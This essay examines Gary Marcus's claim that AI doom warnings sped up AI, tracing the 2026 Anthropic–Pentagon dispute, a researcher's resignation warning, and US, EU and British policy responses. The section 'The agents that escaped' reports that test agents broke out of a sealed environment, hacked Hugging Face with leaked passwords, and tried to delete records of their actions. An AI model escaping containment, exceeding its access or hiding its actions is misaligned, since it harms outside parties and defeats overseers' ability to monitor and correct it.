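Commentators sympathetic to the Pentagon mostly see a dispute about authority. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agreed that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objected to letting a supplier the military relies on keep control over lawful uses of its product. The appeals court also accepted that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

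This explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance". Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, called the threats an abuse of power in a letter released on the day of the ban (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Earlier in February, a senior defense official had said the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

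Anthropic's business interests may also have played a part. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the leading models are nearly interchangeable. Users prefer the best model from one company to a lesser one from another only about six times in ten, so a reputation for trustworthiness is valuable. Standing up to the Pentagon could have earned Anthropic more than it lost. *Let's Be Evil* (2026), by the AI hype critics Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, questions whether the company took much of a stand. But a marketing benefit wouldn't explain Hegseth's side of the dispute, and Anthropic could hardly have known that a ban on its contractors would turn out to be illegal.

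An older dispute suggests that the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic didn't require talk of AGI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Officials were angry then too, although few people thought the software, which recognized objects in video, would decide the course of history.

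The Maven dispute ended without a designation or a presidential order, but the government was much harsher in 2026. A stronger belief in AI could be the reason, but there was also a new administration, and Claude was far more useful than Maven's software. Together, contract authority and politics seem enough to explain both the break and its severity. Talk of AGI may have had more influence on the earlier decision to adopt LLMs so quickly across the military, but the lawsuits provide little evidence about that.

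### Marcus's posts that week

Marcus offered other explanations before he blamed the doomers. On 25 February, two days before the ban, he backed Anthropic's refusal in *Code Red for Humanity?* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that the Trump administration seemed determined to use AI everywhere and was holding Anthropic "at gunpoint", and that the models were far too unreliable for life-and-death decisions. He cited K. Payne's experiment, which put several models through simulated nuclear crises, and reported that they chose the nuclear option in 95 percent of cases. Models may behave differently in a game than when helping an analyst read intelligence reports, but the result is hardly reassuring. The next day Marcus urged his readers to call their senators and representatives.

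Anthropic had given much the same reason for refusing to allow autonomous weapons. So had Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven and then the Pentagon's first joint AI center. In Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Shanahan called it ludicrous even to suggest using any current LLM in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction. People can support Anthropic's limits without believing that AGI is near or that AI could kill everyone.

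Marcus's warning of 25 February also avoids the fault he finds in the doomers' warnings. He told officials that AI doesn't work well enough for war, which is unlikely to make a general want it, but his warning didn't stop the Pentagon either.

On 28 February, in *The whole thing was a scam*, Marcus blamed money for the outcome. He noted that Altman had been working on his deal since Wednesday, before Trump denounced Anthropic, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump. Marcus said he was "no fan of Amodei", but that Anthropic deserved a chance at exactly the same terms. The order of events doesn't prove that the donation bought the contract. It also fits Michael's account that he approached OpenAI himself because he wanted a second supplier.

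In that post Marcus thought OpenAI's deal "wasn't all that different" from what Anthropic had wanted. Two days later, in the essay about doomers, he called it weak and full of loopholes. New reporting may have changed his mind. But the change also allowed a new explanation, in which donations no longer featured and the government wanted to seize a technology it had come to believe in.

Both could be true, since Hegseth might have wanted control of AI because of the hype and chosen OpenAI because of the money. But if donations and connections decided the outcome, as Marcus wrote on 28 February, the doomers are less to blame for it.

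### Control over AI and the speed of AI

If Marcus is right that years of warnings made Hegseth want unrestricted access to AI, the warnings would have contributed to a serious abuse of power. But that wouldn't mean AI developed any faster, because the dispute was about who sets the limits on existing models.

Military demand could speed up AI if it paid for a large share of the research, but Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1 percent of the company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. The $30 billion Anthropic raised from investors in February 2026 was 150 times the agreement's maximum total value. Losing the Pentagon's business evidently didn't slow the company's growth much, since its annualized revenue had grown about fivefold by May.

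The venture firm 1789 Capital, whose partners include Donald Trump Jr., declined to invest in that round because Anthropic advocates AI regulation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience*. In this case a reputation for warning about AI drove away an investor, though Anthropic had no trouble finding the money elsewhere.

Michael's search for redundancy gave more companies a reason to compete for military work. Anthropic had made special versions of Claude for national security users, and its rivals may now do the same with their own models. This work takes some engineers' time, but it is mostly a matter of adapting existing models to secure networks. The government may still pay for military AI research on a large scale, as Landau-Taylor predicted, but in this dispute the Pentagon was a customer for commercial products.

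Government interest can also slow AI down, as it did in June 2026, when an export-control order made Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks.

AI safety advocates influenced this case most clearly through Anthropic, and in two opposite ways. The company told the Pentagon that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Hegseth said that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. Without safety advocates, the Pentagon might therefore have got unrestricted access without a dispute.

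But Anthropic also did more than any other frontier company to bring LLMs into the armed forces. Michael said it had become "deeply embedded" in the department because its rivals hadn't pursued such customers as aggressively or sent engineers to work alongside them. If Anthropic had stayed away, the military would probably have adopted LLMs somewhat later, from a company with fewer objections. This supports Mock's complaint about Anthropic better than his complaint about the warnings, since Anthropic got LLMs into the military through a sales team and a product that worked.

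Even invoking the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do, would have changed little about the pace of research. His department would have got the same Claude it was already using, under a contract with two fewer conditions.

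## The warnings of September 2026 and how governments responded

Six months after Marcus published his essay, a researcher quit Anthropic with a public warning that dominated the news for a week. The events that followed are a useful test of Marcus's argument because he made it in advance. If he is right, a more prominent warning should bring AI companies more money and make governments more eager to have AI. AI safety advocates would expect it to bring more caution.

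### Coxon's thread and the staff who agreed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced the post a week later, when it had 169 million views.

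Later in the thread, Coxon wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of 2030, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. On CNN the next evening, he told Anderson Cooper that today's models scare him less than the idea of AI that makes itself more intelligent.

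Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collects statements that eight other AI researchers and executives made within three days. The most significant came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He confirmed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at over 10 percent within ten years, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called this a common sentiment among her peers. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of getting through safely.

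Coxon was describing what his colleagues fear might happen by 2030, while Hubinger gave a personal estimate for the years to 2036. Someone who puts the chance at over 10 percent can still think that people will probably survive. In 2025 Marcus had put his own figure at about 3 percent, so he and Hubinger may differ more in tone than in numbers.

Nobody surveyed the companies' staff, and employees who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than those who thought he was being silly. Hubinger also worked at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, before joining Anthropic, which fits Landau-Taylor's account of a pipeline from the safety movement into the companies. It also means that some of these employees were afraid before they joined, not because of what they saw at work.

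The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". This was a little unfair, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, made the better complaint that Coxon hadn't said what anyone should do about the danger.

Josh Marshall, who runs the political news site Talking Points Memo, objected in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* that AI researchers were putting percentages on things they had no way to estimate. He traced the habit to venture capital, where investors back ten young companies with nearly absurd plans because one might succeed. Marshall didn't apply this to fundraising, but it suggests how a warning could raise money. An investor who relies on long shots may hear a 10 percent chance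 that AI kills everyone mainly as a 10 percent chance that AI becomes powerful enough to do so.

### Marcus's answer

Marcus's first reaction, within hours, was fairly mild. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon and gave too little attention to current harms. But he found the thread a plausible firsthand account of "self-indulgent and dangerous thought processes" at two leading companies.

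On 10 September, after Coxon's appearance on CNN, Marcus published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He conceded that Coxon had rightly accused the companies of hubris, and that there was good reason to think at least some of them "really believe this kind of thing". He was terrified that many people there had found ways to justify building something they thought so dangerous. He also defended Coxon against people who were calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

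The concession does Marcus's argument no harm, because he had never accused the doomers of lying.

Marcus still rejected the forecast. He didn't believe that machines were trying to take over the world, and he argued that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would need a way to kill everyone. He had never seen a doomer explain that step "with nuance and sophistication", and he thought doomers knew nothing about how wars work. The best attempt he knew was Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he had reviewed for the *Times Literary Supplement*. He liked it as a call to take AI risk seriously but found its account of the extinction weak.

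An advocate could reply that a disaster that killed most people, but not everyone, would be bad enough. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI made a similar point in reply to Hubinger. Wolfe had no figure for the risk of literal extinction, but he saw several ways AI could go badly and called the current pace "frankly terrifying".

The September essay went further than the March one. Marcus now blamed "the last decade of 'Doomer' talk", not just forecasts of imminent AGI. He also dropped most of his hedges, writing that whenever doomers scream that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". He said the resulting concentration of power was highly dangerous in itself, and that enabling OpenAI and Anthropic might prove to be one of the worst things humanity has ever done.

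Marcus gave no examples to support his line about venture capitalists, but it is specific enough to check against what happened next. Chip makers' shares fell the following Monday, and OpenAI raised much less than it was seeking that autumn. Anthropic's stock-market listing succeeded, but the company had been planning it before Coxon resigned. So money doesn't follow every warning, though it might still do so on average.

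Marcus also wrote that doomers had raised close to a billion dollars, and perhaps more, for their own work. If they can raise that much for caution, some of their publicity must have helped caution as well as hurt it. His answer is that the money has not produced a working solution. That is a criticism of the research, and it would apply even if the warnings had never reached investors.

### What governments did in 2026

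Governments took or proposed six main steps on frontier AI during the year, half of them before Coxon's thread.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force | Effect on the pace of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | US executive order on early government access to new models | Voluntary | Unclear; at least one limited release |
| 12 June | US order against two Anthropic models | Binding, under export-control law | Kept both models off the market for 19 days |
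| 2 August | EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding, with fines | None visible |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary | None visible |
| 30 November | Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" | None yet | None |
| By 4 December | Three proposals in the US Congress | None yet | None |

The June order asked companies to let the US government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. It came three months before Coxon's thread, so the thread could not have caused it. Concern about hacking is the likelier cause. Anthropic had announced Mythos less than two months before the order, and Marcus complained in *The White House’s shambolic AI policy* that the order's tests focused mainly on cybersecurity. He thought it was "fantastic" that Trump had encouraged testing before release at all, but that letting companies ignore the order defeated its purpose.

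Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't let them return until 1 July. Of the six steps, only this one is known to have forced a developer to withdraw frontier models from customers. Export-control law is meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, which suggests officials were concerned about national security rather than extinction. The order probably delayed AI by far less than 19 days, since withdrawing a finished model doesn't necessarily stop its developer from training the next one.

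OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October 2026, argued that the order and these interventions amount to licensing in practice, although the order states that it creates no licensing requirement. If so, companies may now be holding models back for weeks without anyone announcing it. Outsiders can't tell because the administration was refusing to release details of the testing framework, as The Information reported in November.

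These measures do not fit well with Marcus's account of state interest. The officials who restricted Anthropic's models presumably thought AI was vital to national security, a belief he accuses doomers of spreading, but here it led them to hold AI back, if only briefly.

### The agents that escaped

On 31 August, a week before the thread, Brangham and Norris's *artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* covered an incident that alarmed people for a different reason. OpenAI had been testing hundreds of agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks without supervision. Without being told to, the agents escaped their sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some tried to delete records of their actions. Anthropic and Meta had had similar incidents.

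Marcus, the programme's guest, agreed that this was alarming but mostly blamed OpenAI. One agent had written that it was using leaked passwords and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and OpenAI had no system that detected this. He called for rules like those in finance, where firms must follow best practices that change over time, and for criminal liability when a company ignores them and causes harm. He also said the agents were "fundamentally not actually that smart".

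A legislator who thinks AGI is fifty years away can still object to an incident like this, in which software broke into another company. The incident also makes it harder to credit Coxon with what governments did that autumn, because officials had read about the agents first.

### The White House accord

Trump at first dismissed the September warnings. Within days of Coxon's thread, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the leading companies to slow down, arguing that the speed of progress now threatened society's existence. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in rapidly* (2026) reported on 14 September that the president had rejected calls for greater oversight.

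Fifteen days later, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Elon Musk and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised robust internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it might make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

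In December the White House added deadlines. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The change within two weeks is the best sign that the September warnings influenced anyone in the White House. Rugaber and colleagues wrote that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about the technology, and Coxon and Amodei had just given those fears wide publicity. But the midterm elections were five weeks away and voters in both parties were angry about data centers, so even a president who cared nothing about extinction would have had good reason to be seen acting on AI.

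None of the promises limits what a company may train or when it may release a model. Trump spent much of the day praising the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported that Trump also said the United States could not afford to lose its lead over China. JD Vance had told Ross Douthat much the same thing sixteen months earlier.

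An executive order signed the same day is unexpected evidence for Marcus's argument. It directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Nick Bostrom used the word as the title of a book about how AI might destroy humanity, and the administration now uses it as a brand name for everything from chatbots upward. It may have picked up the word from the companies, which had used it in their publicity for years. Either way, officials adopted the part of the message that made AI sound impressive.

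Marcus told PBS News on the day of the accord that self-regulation was "not enough", and a week later he said on Fox Business that it left infrastructure vulnerable. Tom Wheeler, who used to run the Federal Communications Commission, agreed. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he pointed out that the companies would decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The government's own ability to check on them also looks shaky. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models grew out of the institute the United States set up after the warnings of 2023. The center is formally independent of the White House, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its officials were now reporting informally to a White House office. Testers who answer to politicians may find it harder to delay a model that the president wants released.

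### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
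- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

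Warnings of catastrophe probably influenced these proposals more than they influenced the White House's actions. A legislator worried about hacking might ask for testing, approval and liability, but hacking would be an odd reason to limit how fast AI improves in general. The idea of such a limit comes from people who fear that humans will lose control of AI, and it resembles what the pause letter asked for in 2023.

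The proposals have not slowed AI development, and may never do so. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That could be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasters are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 must start again. The Democrats' midterm victory gives it a better chance in the next Congress, but Trump could still veto it.

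### Europe and Britain

The European Union has the strongest powers of any government considered here. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

Older warnings deserve some credit for the law. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, barely dealt with general-purpose models, and the Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover them well before it published the pause letter. But groups that weren't concerned with extinction risk also lobbied for this, and ChatGPT made it almost impossible to leave such models out.

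The Commission's first big use of these powers appears to be a response to hacking by AI agents. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If the investigations go ahead, they may lead the companies to test more carefully, and possibly more slowly, which is close to what Marcus asked for on 31 August.

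British Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed the content of the warnings more directly than any other leader discussed here. In a speech on 30 November (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world might be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, a fear Coxon had expressed to CNN. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always stay in control. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

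Burnham may have been responding to METR's finding, published earlier in November, that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. That would still be a warning, though one based on measurements. So far he has offered a negotiation. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, which could delay the law until long after the G20 meets.

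### What the public wants

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on 8 October, found that 64 percent of US adults held this view, including majorities in both parties, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in each.

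American opinion was much the same before Coxon resigned, so his resignation probably doesn't explain these figures. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation, 72 percent of US voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The questions differ, so the small drop since then means little. After three years of warnings, products and scandals, the public is apparently about as uneasy about AI as it was when the pause letter came out.

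People may also want AI to slow down because they worry about their jobs, their electricity bills or their children's homework. None of the six government steps is mainly about jobs, though job worries probably affect the poll results. In a 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous, although the English-language warnings reached all these regions.

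### Whether the warnings have begun to work

The case that warnings have begun to encourage restraint rests largely on who is now giving them. In March 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declined to sign a letter asking for a pause. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown, and Musk and Altman agreed with him. Investors took the idea seriously enough to sell shares in chip makers. Within three months, the president had signed an accord he had seemed to rule out, a draft in Congress included limits on the growth of AI's abilities, and the prime minister of a G7 country had promised to seek an international agreement.

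An advocate of such warnings can add that they influence policy slowly at first and then quickly. The institutes that test models, the European rules and the draft bills all draw on years of work by people who worried about catastrophe before it was respectable to do so. Without that work, governments alarmed by the Hugging Face incident would have had fewer tests to order and fewer experts to consult.

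AI progress has not slowed down, however. METR's evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI soon matched it. Amodei called for all the leading companies to slow down, not for Anthropic to do so alone, so he hasn't broken his word. But his warning has not yet led Anthropic to give anything up, so Marcus's complaint about "lip service" to safety is hard to dismiss.

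Marcus's objection to self-regulation is strong, since a company in a race has little reason to let its own auditor make it lose. But the objection doesn't show that the warnings were a mistake. Politicians are more likely to do more than ask for promises with 64 percent of the public behind them, and the doomers helped bring the subject to the public's attention.

The SAFE AI Act would give Marcus much of what he asked for on television in August, including evaluators who don't work for the companies and liability for harm. It would also restrain AI's abilities, as the doomers want, to guard against a danger he thinks is remote. He accepted a similar compromise in 2024, when he supported SB 1047.
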